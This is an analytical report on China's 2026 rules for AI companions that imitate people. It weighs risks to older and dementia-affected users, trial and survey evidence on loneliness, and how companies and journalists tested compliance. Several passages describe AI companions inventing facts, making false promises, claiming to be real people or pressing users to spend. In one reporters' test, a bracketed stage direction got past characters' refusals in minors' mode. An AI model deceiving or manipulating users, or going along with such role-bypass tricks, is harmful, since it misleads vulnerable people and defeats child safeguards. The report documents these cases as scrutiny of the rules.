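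Users can be deceived even when they know they are talking to a machine. A language model that plays a living son has only the information it has been given, so when his mother asks how work is going, it may invent a promotion and leave her with a false idea of his life. A model that imitates a dead husband can invent wishes, such as that he always wanted his widow to sell the flat.

Dementia makes users much harder to protect. Labels and two-hour reminders depend on the user's memory, and a woman with dementia may read that she is talking to AI and an hour later believe that her late husband has called. If the companion corrects her, she may learn of his death as if for the first time, but playing along would deceive someone who cannot see through it. Article 18 requires the provider to make clear that the user is dealing with AI, so playing along is legally risky even where a kind nurse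 might do it.

The ban would have done less to prevent fraud than it might seem, because a criminal who clones a grandson's voice to ask for bail money does not register with the CAC or follow its rules. But a lawful industry that imitates relatives could make the crime easier. According to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026), a handful of photographs or a short voice recording can be enough for a convincing replica. A company in this industry would hold such recordings together with pet names, details of family quarrels and perhaps the name of the user's bank, so a single leak would give a fraudster nearly everything needed. An older man who talks to an imitation of his grandson every day may also find it less strange when a fraudster posing as the grandson calls with an unusual request. 陈兵 warns that virtual humans could become a new and well-hidden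 tool for defrauding older people.

The last worry is that an AI companion imitating a relative could reduce contact with the real one. Under Chinese law, family members who live apart from an older relative must visit or get in touch often. A son who knows that an AI imitating him rings his mother every evening may feel that he has done his duty, and she may stop asking when he will visit. The companion could also encourage contact, for example by reminding her to ring her son on his birthday.

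These arguments are strong against an imitation of a living son that he installs for his mother with dementia, but weak against a service that a healthy widow chooses so she can hear her late husband's voice on their anniversary. The draft would have forbidden both and the final text allows both, although a rule could have distinguished them by who chose the service and whether the user understands it.

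### How far the general bans fill the gap

Three general rules still apply when an AI imitates a user's relative. Article 8 bans pandering and emotional manipulation, and Article 10 bans services from making it a goal to create dependence or replace social contact.

The protections for older users work best when money is involved. 段 and colleagues read the rule on manipulation as covering improper sales and investment advice. If an AI imitating a woman's grandson tells her that he will worry himself sick unless she buys a year's supply of ginseng, the provider has very likely broken this rule.

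Dependence is harder to deal with. Suppose a widow gives up her choir because she prefers to spend her evenings with an AI imitation of her late husband. The provider can answer that its product never flattered her and even told her to go out more. Her attachment may come from the likeness alone, which Article 8 does not forbid.

If a son stops visiting his mother, who has an AI companion, their relationship suffers because of his choice, not because the companion pandered to her. A company that advertised its companion as "the son who always has time" would be in trouble under Article 10 for stating that its goal was to replace a real relationship, but a company that sold the same product with a more tactful slogan might not be.

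Rules about content tend to miss such cases, and 马宇菲 gives one reason in the Legal Daily (法治日报). A persona's name, character, way of speaking and life story shape the relationship for as long as it lasts, 马 argues, but they are not themselves content, so a regulator who checks single replies would not examine them. Long-term memory makes this harder, because the system gradually learns the user's emotional weak points, and a later review of its messages may not reveal how it used them. The deleted ban applied directly to the persona, so an inspector could have registered as a 70-year-old and checked whether the app offered a daughter persona.

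The general rules also lost wording that would have been useful for protecting older users. The draft forbade "false promises" that seriously affect users' behaviour, and it listed misleading information as a way of inducing unreasonable decisions. The final text omits both and refers to "emotional manipulation and other means". A chatbot imitating a user's son is likely to make false promises. If it says he will be home for the Spring Festival and his mother cancels a trip to her sister's, a regulator would now have to fit the case under "other means" and show that it harmed her legal rights or interests.

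The bans offer reasonable protection against companies that exploit older users' affection for profit, but they do little for users who are merely confused or whose families have stopped visiting.

### Rules on imitating real people and the dead

The CAC released its draft rules on digital virtual humans on 3 April 2026 and took comments until 6 May. *Draft rules to regulate digital human services* (Li, 2026) describes them as aimed at fraud, impersonation and harmful content. In August 陈兵 was still calling for their early adoption, and the CAC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

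CTILS's *Analysis of China’s Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) defines a digital virtual human as a virtual figure in a non-physical world that simulates human appearance and has features such as a voice, behaviour, interaction or a personality. Software or a real person may control the figure. This definition is wider than the human-like AI measures in that it includes a fraudster who uses a grandson's face on a live video call. It is also narrower, because a companion that only writes or speaks has no appearance and a robot is a physical object. An imitated husband on the telephone or inside a plush toy would therefore seem to fall outside it.

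For figures within the definition, the main protection is consent. According to 段 and colleagues, a company would need a person's separate consent before using sensitive personal information, such as the face, to build a virtual human. If the person withdrew consent, the company would have to deregister the figure. It could not use the figure to demean anyone and would have to continuously display a notice containing the words "digital human". GDN Online adds that the draft would forbid using virtual humans to get past identity checks, which matters to anyone whose bank recognises customers by their face. CTILS mentions alerts against addiction. The draft's fines are the same as those in the measures.

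Other legal rules already cover much of this. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidelines that bar anyone from creating or distributing a recognisable AI replica of another person's face or voice without consent, Xinhua reports. Under the guidelines, an AI provider may also be liable if it is notified of infringing output and does not act in time. The lawyer Wang Jun told the Legal Daily (法治日报) that the Civil Code protects a person's voice by reference to the rules on likeness, and that anyone who uses a synthetic likeness for fraud risks criminal prosecution. Mr Chen therefore needs his son's permission before Evening Tea may speak in the son's voice. It is less certain whether he needs permission for a text-only companion that uses the son's name and turns of phrase.

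段 and colleagues report that the virtual-human draft contains rules on using a dead person's identity, and they give dead relatives as an example of figures that users may come to treat as real people. The dead cannot consent to such use, but the Civil Code already lets their spouse, children and parents sue if their name or likeness is misused. This works when a stranger puts a dead man's face in an advertisement, but less well when his relatives disagree. His widow may want to talk to an AI version of him every night while his daughter finds the idea unbearable, and the law protects both of them.

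All of these rules protect the person the AI imitates. A mother may still believe she is speaking to her son even if he has consented in writing and the company displays its notice. The virtual-human draft protects users in one case, by forbidding virtual intimate relationships, but GDN Online reports that this applies only to people under 18. If officials removed the ban on imitating relatives because they expected the other rules to cover it, those rules as drafted would not have protected older users.

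### Age and mental condition

董 and 汪's objection to sorting users by age alone also applies among older users. Article 15 treats a 72-year-old retired judge who wants help with crosswords the same as a 72-year-old man who no longer recognises his street.

董 and 汪 mention an American lawsuit that shows how an age limit can miss vulnerable adults. In December 2025, plaintiffs sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced a user's paranoid delusions and contributed to his killing his mother and himself. 董 and 汪 note that the man was 56 and had a long history of alcohol abuse, self-harm and mental illness. The Chinese measures would have treated him as an ordinary adult until he showed signs of dependence or crisis.

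Vietnam's AI law, as 董 and 汪 describe it, forbids exploiting the weaknesses of children, older people, disabled people, ethnic minorities and people without legal capacity. That list is broader than China's, but it still protects people according to the group they belong to, so it would cover a capable member of an ethnic minority and might leave out a recently bereaved man of 50.

董 and 汪 propose new wording for two articles so that the rules consider mental condition as well as age. Article 13 would restore the draft's requirement that minors and older people give a guardian's or emergency contact's details when they register, and would extend it to users with intellectual disabilities or mental health problems. A new provision after Article 15 would have providers guide the users added to Article 13 to name the contact whose consent they would need for emotional companionship. The wording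 does not mention dementia, but it is presumably meant to cover disorders that impair understanding.

Before a user switched on an intense function, the provider would assess the risk using a questionnaire, age verification and signs in the user's behaviour. A user or guardian could also submit a medical report. If the report and the provider's own test disagreed, the more cautious result would apply. The provider would repeat the test when the user's behaviour changed markedly or a warning was triggered. This matters for dementia, because a user who understood the service when she signed up may not understand it two years later. Users who objected to a result could submit newer medical evidence. Providers could not use the results for advertising profiles or to charge some users more.

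The result would then determine the service:

- **Low risk:** the ordinary safeguards.
- **Some risk, with basic judgement intact:** time limits, fewer functions or stronger reminders.
- **High risk, with no guardian or other support:** restrictions on the most immersive functions, or their suspension.

董 and 汪 do not propose restoring the ban on imitating relatives. Their revised Article 2 would list services that simulate relatives, teachers, students or colleagues as typical examples of what the measures regulate, which assumes that such services are allowed. An imitated husband would presumably count as an intense function, available to the retired judge but restricted for the man who gets lost on his own street. This reflects the real difference between the two users better than either the draft or the final text does.

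There are serious practical objections to this assessment. The company would be testing its own customers, and it earns more if they pass. The assessment would also measure digital literacy, so a sharp-minded farmer who has never used a smartphone could be rated high risk. 董 and 汪 say that a result should not in principle shut anyone out, but the strictest limits would fall on people who have nobody to support them. A childless widower with early dementia, for example, might lose the companion because he has nobody to support him, which is also why he wanted it.

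## Does AI companionship help older people?

Companion robots and voice assistants probably improve older people's mood a little, and a few trials have found that they reduce loneliness. But most of this evidence comes from pet-like robots, scripted devices and programmes that lasted a few weeks. The measures mainly concern companions that run on language models and remember a user for months, which researchers have hardly tested. Evidence of harm is also limited, and much of it comes from younger people.

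### Reviews of the trials

Randomised trials assign the companion by chance, so the groups should otherwise be much alike. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) pooled eight such trials, which had 611 participants in total and lasted 2 to 12 weeks. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026) reviewed 34 trials of care robots, whose patients included both older people and children. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of robots, voice assistants and chatbots for older people without dementia.

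The table gives the average improvement, measured in standard deviations, which show how widely people's scores vary. The range after each figure is the 95% confidence interval, and positive numbers favour the companion.

| Review | Compared with | Loneliness | Depression | Quality of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gou and colleagues | People without the companion | 0.67 (−1.23 to 2.57) | 0.25 (0.02 to 0.48) | Not pooled |
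| Kim and Jeon | People without the robot | Not pooled | 0.20 (−0.08 to 0.49) | 0.15 (−0.41 to 0.71) |
| Satake and colleagues | The same people beforehand | 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52) | 0.46 (0.33 to 0.60) | Not pooled |

An improvement of 0.25 means that the average person with a companion ended up less depressed than about 60% of people without one. The effect is small and may not come from companionship. One of the larger trials in the review by Gou and colleagues tested a computer program for cognitive training, and another tested a robot that led memory and thinking exercises. Such programmes had more consistent effects than those designed to provide company.

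Kim and Jeon found no statistically significant effect on depression, but their estimate of 0.20 is close to 0.25. The reviews differ more in how certain they consider the evidence. Gou and colleagues rate the certainty of their evidence on depression as moderate, while Kim and Jeon rate theirs as very low and conclude that it does not yet support routine clinical use of care robots. The only significant benefit Kim and Jeon found was for neuropsychiatric symptoms, such as delusions and apathy in dementia. That result rested on six studies, and removing any one of five of them made it non-significant.

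The interval for loneliness in the first row runs from a very large benefit to serious harm. Only three of the eight trials measured loneliness, with 201 participants in total. These trials therefore don't establish whether companions reduce loneliness, increase it or have no effect.

Satake and colleagues report better results, but they could only compare people's scores before and after using the device. People often join a study when they feel especially low, and would have felt somewhat better a month later anyway. The studies were small, with a median of 18 people using the device, and none had assessors who didn't know who had used it.

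### Robots, speakers and human operators

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports one of the most encouraging trials, conducted in and around Tokyo. The 73 participants were aged 65 or over, lived alone and felt lonely. About half had a small talking robot at home for four weeks, and the others received nothing. On a loneliness scale from 20 to 80, scores fell by 3.7 points with the robot and by 0.6 without it. The 3.1-point difference was statistically significant, but when planning the trial the researchers had assumed a meaningful difference would be 7 points. Wellbeing also improved, while depression did not change significantly.

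However, human operators, working in shifts around the clock, wrote the robot's replies, and relatives could also send messages through it. The trial is good evidence that lonely people in their eighties will talk to a machine and feel somewhat better for it, but it did not test whether software could do the operators' job. If the participants knew that people were answering, some of the benefit may have come from that.

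Other devices have had mixed results. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, half of whom received an AI care robot. Their loneliness, social isolation and depression all improved relative to the control group. The review also reports that falls in loneliness with Hyodol, a South Korean robot doll, were not statistically significant. Murayama and Takase also mention a trial in care homes of Pepper, a humanoid robot, that found no significant change in loneliness.

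*Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults* covers a parrot-shaped robot that hatches from an egg and grows into an adult. After people spent time with it, their loneliness scores differed significantly from those of a control group. A robot like this needs very little language to have an effect, which suggests looking after something may matter as much as conversation.

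The design of a speaker also matters. *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults* reports a comparison in which the median loneliness score fell by 0.45 points with voice assistants that had video and by 0.15 with those that had only sound. Voice assistants are therefore too varied to judge as a single category, even before considering language models.

### Companions built on language models

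Only one of the 17 studies that Satake and colleagues reviewed used a language model, and it lacked the figures they needed to include it in their calculations. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Align With Person‐Centred Principles in Mental Health Nursing?* describes the study, in which Wang and Li compared ChatGPT with mindfulness therapy for people over 60 in China, without assigning them at random. Four people completed the ChatGPT programme and eight completed the mindfulness programme. Participants liked the company but found ChatGPT robotic. The study was too small to show that either programme worked.

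Most of the other research is about whether older people like a product. *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* (2026) describes a voice-based companion that talks with older people about their memories. They gave it average scores of 4.24 out of 5 for enjoyment and 3.92 for intention to use it, but were concerned about emotional dependence. In another study, described in the scoping review on loneliness, 17 older people in London and eight patients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka discussed a robot that uses a language model. They thought it could provide company but worried about slow replies, shallow conversation, privacy and the loss of human contact.

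Better evidence may come, but not immediately. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026) reports that in November 2026 researchers were still at an early stage of placing a language-model assistant in the flats of older people in assisted living.

Older trials of companions such as robot seals do not establish that the new companions are effective, and the lack of reported harm in those trials is little reassurance that the new ones are safe. Unlike a robot seal, a language model can follow a widower's story about his honeymoon and ask a sensible question about the hotel, but it can also agree with him that his daughter is selfish or tell him to stop taking his tablets.

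### Studies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan

The review by Gou and colleagues includes a trial from Taiwan with 118 people, whose average age was about 82. One group met a companion robot for half an hour a week over six weeks, or three hours in total, and the researchers measured depression and loneliness. Participants attended the sessions in groups, so they also had each other's company, which a companion app at home does not provide.

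*Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* describes a trial, apparently from Hong Kong, in which researchers alternated periods with and without a talking humanoid robot called Kabochan for 103 nursing-home residents. By week 16, residents' neuropsychiatric symptoms were causing caregivers significantly less distress. The symptoms returned after the researchers took the robot away. This makes it more likely that the robot caused the improvement, but it also suggests that residents could get worse if a provider shut down a service they had come to rely on.

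*The impact of information technology applications on the quality of life* reports interviews with disabled residents of nursing homes in mainland China. One resident said a robot listened and was funny, and called it "much better than being alone". Being better than solitude is a low standard, but solitude may be the realistic alternative for a resident whose carers have no time to chat.

#### The Guangzhou survey

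The most relevant Chinese evidence is a survey of older people who use AI in everyday life. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou between March and May 2026, recruiting them through six community health centres and the neighbourhoods they serve. In the previous three months, 168 people (39%) had used AI for company or reassurance, to share their day, or to express feelings. The sample was not random, so the proportion in the whole city could be quite different.

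Of these users, 84% talked to Doubao and 34% to DeepSeek, with some using both. Both are general-purpose chatbots, so older people may be getting much of their AI companionship from the services whose status under Article 2 is least clear.

The researchers measured loneliness on a scale from 3 to 9 and adjusted for differences such as age, income, health, recent bereavement and contact with friends and family:

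- **Users and non-users.** People who used AI for company scored about 1.2 points lower than people who did not, meaning that they were less lonely.
- **Human contact.** The gap was 1.6 points among people with relatively weak social networks and 0.7 among those with relatively strong ones.
- **Dependence.** Among users, each extra point on a five-point dependence scale went with 0.75 points more loneliness. The questions asked, for example, whether users felt unsettled when the AI was unavailable and found it hard to stop talking to it.
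- **Frequency.** How often people used AI had no clear association with loneliness.

The findings may mean that AI helps most where human company is scarce, but Chen and colleagues surveyed people only once, so they did not know how lonely users had been before they started using AI. Users were also better educated and more confident with smartphones than non-users. The researchers adjusted for both differences, but could not adjust for traits such as curiosity, which might make a person both less lonely and more willing to try a chatbot. Cause and effect could also run in either direction in the result for dependence, since lonely people may rely more on AI.

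American research on a different group suggests the opposite. According to PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026), Stanford researchers analysed conversations from over 1,000 users of Character.AI, an app for creating and talking to characters. People with small social networks who used it to make virtual friends had poor wellbeing. This may have been true before they used the app, so neither study shows how starting to use a companion would affect an isolated person in Guangzhou.

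### The Finnish study of Replika users

In July, *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (杨, 2026), a Chinese state media article, cited a two-year Finnish study of nearly 2,000 chatbot users to help explain the new rules. The article said that AI companions could ease loneliness, but that long-term use was linked to more anxiety, depression and other negative emotions.

The original study, *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), inferred users' mental health from their posts on Reddit, a public discussion site, rather than following them for two years and testing it. It analysed what 1,984 users of the companion app Replika had posted in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. Software estimated how many of their posts sounded lonely, depressed, anxious or suicidal. The researchers then compared the changes with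 those among similar Reddit users who discussed general chatbots, voice assistants or no AI at all.

The share of posts that sounded lonely rose by roughly half a percentage point more among Replika users than in each comparison group. Posts that sounded suicidal rose by between 0.6 and 1.4 percentage points more, and signs of depression also increased. Signs of anxiety rose significantly relative to only two of the three groups. Replika users also wrote more about other people, which the researchers count as a possible benefit.

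The idea that companions ease loneliness comes mainly from the other half of the study, interviews with 18 users of companion apps. Many said the apps comforted them, made them feel heard or let them rehearse difficult conversations. But one said that Replika was "enough for me" and that friends no longer seemed necessary.

Yuan and colleagues give no ages for the Reddit users, and none of the people they interviewed was over 50. They note that Reddit users tend to be younger and more often male. The study therefore provides very little evidence about older people who talk to smart speakers.

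The researchers also state that their study cannot establish true causality. A man might join a Replika forum after a divorce and then write lonelier posts because of the divorce. Matching him with someone whose earlier posts were similar would not solve this. His first forum post may also come months after he first used the app, so the "before" period could include Replika use. Aalto University's press release, *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, calls the work one of the first causal, long-term studies, but also says it gives no definitive answer on whether relying on AI for emotional support is good or bad.

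### Evidence on particular harms

#### Dependence

The same article by 杨 quotes Wang Zhechen, a psychologist at Fudan University, who says that children and older adults are more likely to become attached to AI. This is plausible, but the article cites no study that compares age groups. In the Guangzhou survey, users averaged 2.69 on the dependence scale, slightly below its midpoint. The researchers wrote the questions themselves, and there is no established score above which dependence becomes harmful.

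Studies of the general adult population give some reason for concern. MIT Media Lab's *Supportive addictive abusive how AI companions affect our mental health* describes a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users, in which heavy use was associated with more loneliness and less social contact. This finding is a correlation despite the randomisation, and lonely participants may have used ChatGPT more.

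Longer studies may help separate cause from effect. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness study finds*, apparently reporting on the same research, says that people who turn to chatbots when lonely may end up lonelier. Still, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the wider literature, concludes that researchers have documented dependence in some groups but have not yet measured how often AI causes it in the population.

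#### Less human contact

Trials with older people rarely check whether a companion reduces contact with other people. None of the studies in the review by Satake and colleagues measured social isolation with a validated scale. Murayama and Takase asked people in the Tokyo trial how often they saw or telephoned friends and relatives, and the robot made no significant difference. However, the trial lasted only four weeks, a short time for friendships to weaken.

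Relatives may also change their behaviour. *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* reports that family carers feared robots would make older people lonelier. The paper cites earlier research suggesting that robots that do housework or make video calls easier may lead families to visit less, but that companion robots may reduce loneliness. A trial that measures only how older people feel could miss a drop in family visits.

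#### Confusion in people with dementia

Many robot trials involve people with dementia, but the outcomes Kim and Jeon pooled do not include whether patients mistook the robot for a living thing or a person. Such a mistake matters much more with a companion that speaks in a dead husband's voice than with a toy animal. There is a little research on companions that use language models. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* describes eight people with early-stage dementia who tried one based on GPT-4 for about a month. They liked its novelty but wanted more consistent and meaningful conversation, and they stressed that human connection was irreplaceable. People with early-stage dementia can often explain what they think of a chatbot, but those with advanced dementia, who are probably at greater risk of confusion, may be unable to.

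#### Wrong health advice

Older people already ask AI medical questions. 杨 describes a 78-year-old retired teacher in Changchun who has asked whether she can eat sweet potatoes with diabetes and take her blood-pressure medicine with a cold remedy. 杨 praises the answers as thoughtful and well organised but doesn't say whether a doctor or pharmacist checked them. Some cold remedies contain decongestants that can raise blood pressure, so a confident wrong answer could cause serious harm.

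Trials of companions provide little evidence about wrong medical advice, because none of the three large reviews pooled data on it. Most trials are far too small to detect a rare but serious error. If one user in 1,000 received dangerous advice each month, a four-week trial with 34 users would most likely include no such case.

### Evidence for the two-hour reminder

Nobody appears to have tested a two-hour reminder on older people. In a survey published in November 2026, Chen and colleagues list user-controlled reminders among the ideas that still need evaluation. Yuan and colleagues propose pausing the chat after a certain time and suggesting a walk or a call to a friend, but did not test this.

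Many users may never see the reminder. MIT Media Lab reports that more than 90% of surveyed companion users said their sessions lasted less than an hour. The survey was not specific to older people, though, and retired people may have more time to talk. Some older people do talk to machines a lot. In one study in the dementia review, participants averaged 198 dialogues a day with a companion robot over four to six weeks. In the Guangzhou survey, a quarter of users talked to AI at least five days a week, but the survey did not record how long their conversations lasted.

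The survey also gives some reason to doubt that time spent is the right warning sign. Lonelier respondents tended to be more dependent on the AI, but they did not clearly use it more often. The reminder could still help people who lose track of time.

A provider with many older users could test the reminder fairly easily by showing different versions to randomly chosen groups and comparing their loneliness and contact with other people six months later. The wording would be worth testing too. One person Yuan and colleagues interviewed said a chatbot had advised him to look for more people when he had nobody around. A reminder to see friends could be painful for someone in his position, whereas the time and address of a nearby lunch club might be useful.

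### Evidence for the ban on replacing social contact

The research gives some support to the ban in Article 10, because a few users describe withdrawing from other people. But it does not show how often this happens to older users or whether the ban prevents it.

In Guangzhou, the difference in loneliness associated with AI companionship was largest among people with few human contacts. A 90-year-old man who has outlived his friends may talk to an AI companion during hours he would otherwise spend in silence. The ban applies to the provider's goals, so it doesn't prevent this use. A broader rule against any use that replaces human company could exclude the people with the most to gain.

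There also appears to be no trial testing whether companions designed to encourage older people's contact with others actually increase it. The Tokyo robot passed on messages from relatives, but participants' contact with other people did not change significantly. A longer trial could compare an ordinary companion with one that suggests calling a particular friend or going to a local event.

The Guangzhou survey measured people's social ties with six standard questions about how many relatives and friends they were in touch with, could confide in and could ask for help. If providers asked volunteers these questions every six months, inspectors would have some evidence beyond the company's own account of its goals. A steady fall in these numbers would be a good reason to examine the product's design, though it would not prove that the companion caused the fall.

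## What have companies and regulators done under the rules?

By 15 July 2026, three technology companies had stopped offering customised AI characters in their general-purpose chatbots, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao. Dedicated companion apps stayed open and tightened some checks, mainly to protect minors. Regulators do not appear to have published any penalty under the measures, and there is little sign yet that companies are targeting older users.

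### The withdrawal of customised characters

The companies called these characters "agents". According to 杨, users could choose a character's personality and rules, and the characters included virtual lovers and imitations of the dead. The dates and reasons below come from 每日经济新闻 (National Business Daily)'s *突发！豆包、千问* (2026) and, for Yuanbao, from Southern Metropolis Daily's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026).

| Chatbot and owner | End of the function | Reason given | Old conversations |
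|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 15 July | "Product function adjustment" | Users could save them until 15 October |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 15 July; an earlier date of 10 July for human-like and user-made characters | "Function upgrade and maintenance", given with the earlier date | Lost when the function closed |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 30 June | None reported | None reported |

The measures are very probably the main cause of the withdrawal, since Doubao and Qwen both chose the day the measures took effect. Neither of the known reasons mentions them, however. Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, told Southern Metropolis Daily that the companies feared a character that a user had built to draft documents might acquire an emotional memory and become a companion without the company noticing. Zhang said there were too many characters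 to inspect one by one, so closing the function was safer. In an interview with Science and Technology Daily, Sang Jitao of Beijing Jiaotong University also linked the withdrawal to long-term memory and personas.

The companies had other reasons. Tian Feng, who runs a technology research institute, told Southern Metropolis Daily that leading platforms were already moving towards paid tools for work. Hosting a large number of characters written by users brought them legal risk and did little for that business.

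It is unclear whether any of the three has since restored the function. Even if Doubao has, its users could not have recovered their old characters, because the company's notice ruled out recovery after 15 October.

ByteDance still offers AI companions through a separate app, Maoxiang, and its notice directed users there to create new characters. Tian expects other large companies to separate companions from their main apps too, because a separate app can have its own content review and age limits. The separation also makes the law easier to apply, since Maoxiang clearly falls under Article 2 and a general assistant may not.

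Many users also moved. Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (2026) describes people discussing how to transfer a character's personality to Maoxiang or its competitors Xingye and Zhumengdao, and AI companion companies buying advertisements to attract these users.

The effect on older users was probably smaller. Most of the older people in the Guangzhou survey who used AI for company talked to Doubao, but the survey does not show whether they had customised characters. Anyone who simply opened Doubao and chatted could carry on doing so after 15 July.

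### Identity checks at EVE and MoMood

EVE now accepts only adults and requires real-name verification at login, according to Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规落地，多平台未成年人使用权限进一步收紧* (2026). MoMood asks users whether they are 18 or over and verifies those who say yes. Beijing Daily mentions the emergency-contact requirement only for MoMood, but 钟 says both apps have it.

MoMood had closed on 21 May to comply with the rules. Another app, EchoMe, disappeared from app stores that month after the internet regulator in its home district of Hangzhou intervened. The district office said it was responding to an investigation of several companion apps that Southern Metropolis Daily had just published. The newspaper's investigation therefore contributed at least as much to EchoMe's disappearance as the measures, which were not yet in force. MoMood's emergency contact is easier to link to the measures because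 it matches a specific requirement in Article 12.

### Tests by journalists

Reporters tested companion apps just before the measures took effect, in the first two days after, and about a month later. Southern Metropolis Daily's *AI拟人化新规前夜，实测十款应用未成年人模式，仍默许亲密交互* (2026) describes the earliest test, and Beijing News' *AI陪伴新规满月* (2026) describes the latest.

| | Published 14 July | Published 16–17 July | Published 24 August |
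|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 10 | Several, including EVE, MoMood, Maoxiang, Xingye and Zhumengdao | 8 |
| Identity checks | 2 apps had a way to verify age | Compulsory at EVE and MoMood; not at sign-up on the other three | Compulsory at 2 apps, without face recognition |
| Minors' mode | All 10 had one; none fully blocked intimate roles | Fewer characters and shorter hours | Users could skip it at 6 apps |
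| Two-hour reminder | Not seen at 7 apps | Present at Maoxiang and Zhumengdao | No result reported |
| User in extreme distress | 1 app showed a helpline | No result reported | No result reported |

In the July test of ten apps, reporters switched on the minors' mode and asked characters to become their father, sister or boyfriend. Some characters refused at first. The reporters then typed a stage direction in brackets, saying that time had passed and the two had grown fond of each other, and several characters accepted the romance as fact. The apps were checking single messages and losing track of the relationship, the weakness 马 describes in content rules.

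The reporters also asked characters whether they were real people. Several stayed in role, and one proposed meeting at a dance company's rehearsal room. When a reporter expressed extreme distress, only Zhumengdao displayed a 24-hour helpline, while most of the others offered simple comfort. None of this breached the measures yet, but it gives a baseline for judging what came later.

Maoxiang is the clearest before-and-after case. In the July test, a character in its minors' mode agreed to be the user's father and asked to be the only one to hear the user's secrets. Two days later, Beijing Daily found that the minors' mode still displayed characters but no longer let users open them. Because the change was so fast and addressed exactly what Article 14 forbids, it was almost certainly a response to the measures. The two-hour reminders at Maoxiang and Zhumengdao also closely match the text of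 the measures.

Maoxiang's age detection was much weaker. When a reporter claimed to be 13, the app displayed a warning about minors, but the reporter could close it and carry on. Zhumengdao's minors' mode limited use to 40 minutes a day and spending to 200 yuan a month. But one of the few characters it kept for children aged 9 to 15 was a "praise simulator" that had agreed to be a reporter's partner in the earlier test. It is unclear whether the company had since fixed the character.

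In August, users could dismiss the notice about the minors' mode and enter the adult version at six of the eight apps. The other two required a name and identity number, which a child can borrow. One pupil in the last year of junior high school had four accounts and had passed the checks with the identity numbers of both parents and a sister. Beijing News did not name most of the apps it tested, so its figures cannot show whether compliance improved or worsened after July.

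#### Labels and charges

In July, Beijing Daily checked dozens of characters and found that their AI labels were often hard to see, with small grey text that almost blended into the portraits. Xingye also interrupted a conversation after about ten exchanges to announce a newly discovered "document" that cost the equivalent of 4 yuan to open.

In August, users complained to Beijing News that characters had become colder and duller, and that better conversation now cost extra. One app sold a "heartbeat mode" that promised more romantic tension, with five free uses a day. Industry figures blamed both compliance work and the apps' business model. The measures cannot fully explain the decline, since the pupil with four accounts had noticed it in the second half of 2025, and the CAC did not publish the draft until 27 December.

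The measures do not forbid paid modes, but a provider might breach Article 8 if it used a character's affection to push someone into unreasonable spending. In the Legal Daily (法治日报), 崔 proposes that providers disclose that the service is AI and explain its limits and important charges. Providers of services that resemble counselling would also have to make clear that they have no professional qualification.

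The published tests focus on minors. No reporter described posing as a 75-year-old, mentioning a large money transfer to a stranger, or trying to end a chat with a character that urged them to stay. The tests therefore provide almost no evidence on whether companies follow Article 15 on older users or Article 19 on leaving.

### The enforcement record

Neither the CAC nor its provincial offices appear to have published a summons, removal, fine or completed security assessment under the measures by early December 2026. They may still have acted, because officials can summon a company or order a correction without announcing it, and providers submit their assessments to the provincial office rather than to the public.

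The best-known figure for removals predates enforcement of the measures. On 26 June, Shanghai's internet regulator announced that it had removed more than 14,000 AI characters in the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI, 每日经济新闻 reported. The targets included gambling and a tool for digitally undressing people. Shanghai also briefed nearly 100 platforms on the coming measures.

The CAC then announced a four-month national campaign to protect minors online. According to Southern Metropolis Daily's *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (2026), the first phase targeted suggestive AI personas, among many other problems, and the second included checks on how users enter and leave minors' modes. These checks overlap with the measures, so the campaign may have improved compliance with them. If an app fixes its minors' mode now, it will be hard to tell whether the campaign or the measures led to the change.

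Both campaigns deal mostly with content or with children, where breaches are comparatively easy to identify. Inspectors can photograph an obscene character, but they have no agreed way to prove that a character has made a user, such as a widow, dependent on it. Zhang Linghan considers the lack of a threshold for intervention the biggest difficulty in applying the measures.

### The U1 companion robot

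On 30 June the Shenzhen company UBTECH launched the U1, a human-sized robot with silicone skin that it sells for emotional companionship. The half-body version costs 119,800 yuan (about US$17,000), the standard full-body version 169,800 yuan, and the most expensive version 990,000 yuan. China Science Daily's *“陪伴型”超仿生人形机器人首发订单量破万* (2026) reports 13,361 orders, more than 12 times the number of full-size humanoids that UBTECH sold in 2025.

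Customers ordered by paying a deposit of 3,000 yuan before UBTECH revealed the prices, according to Yicai's *最高近百万元的“赛博伴侣”，谁会买单？* (2026). The deposit was refundable, according to 每日经济新闻's *机器人伴侣来了！10天预售3800台 搭载养成系情感大模型* (2026), so many orders might not become sales. Zhejiang Daily's *优必选超仿生机器人亮相，预售订单破万台 你会买个“赛博伴侣”回家吗* (2026) reports that one customer, a 40-year-old fan of romance games in Hangzhou, said she was hesitating after seeing the price. UBTECH planned to start deliveries on 16 September and deliver 10,000 robots by the end of the year, according to DoNews' *优必选打起“感情牌”，赛博情感陪伴是一门好生意吗？* (2026). It is unclear how many customers have paid the balance or received a robot.

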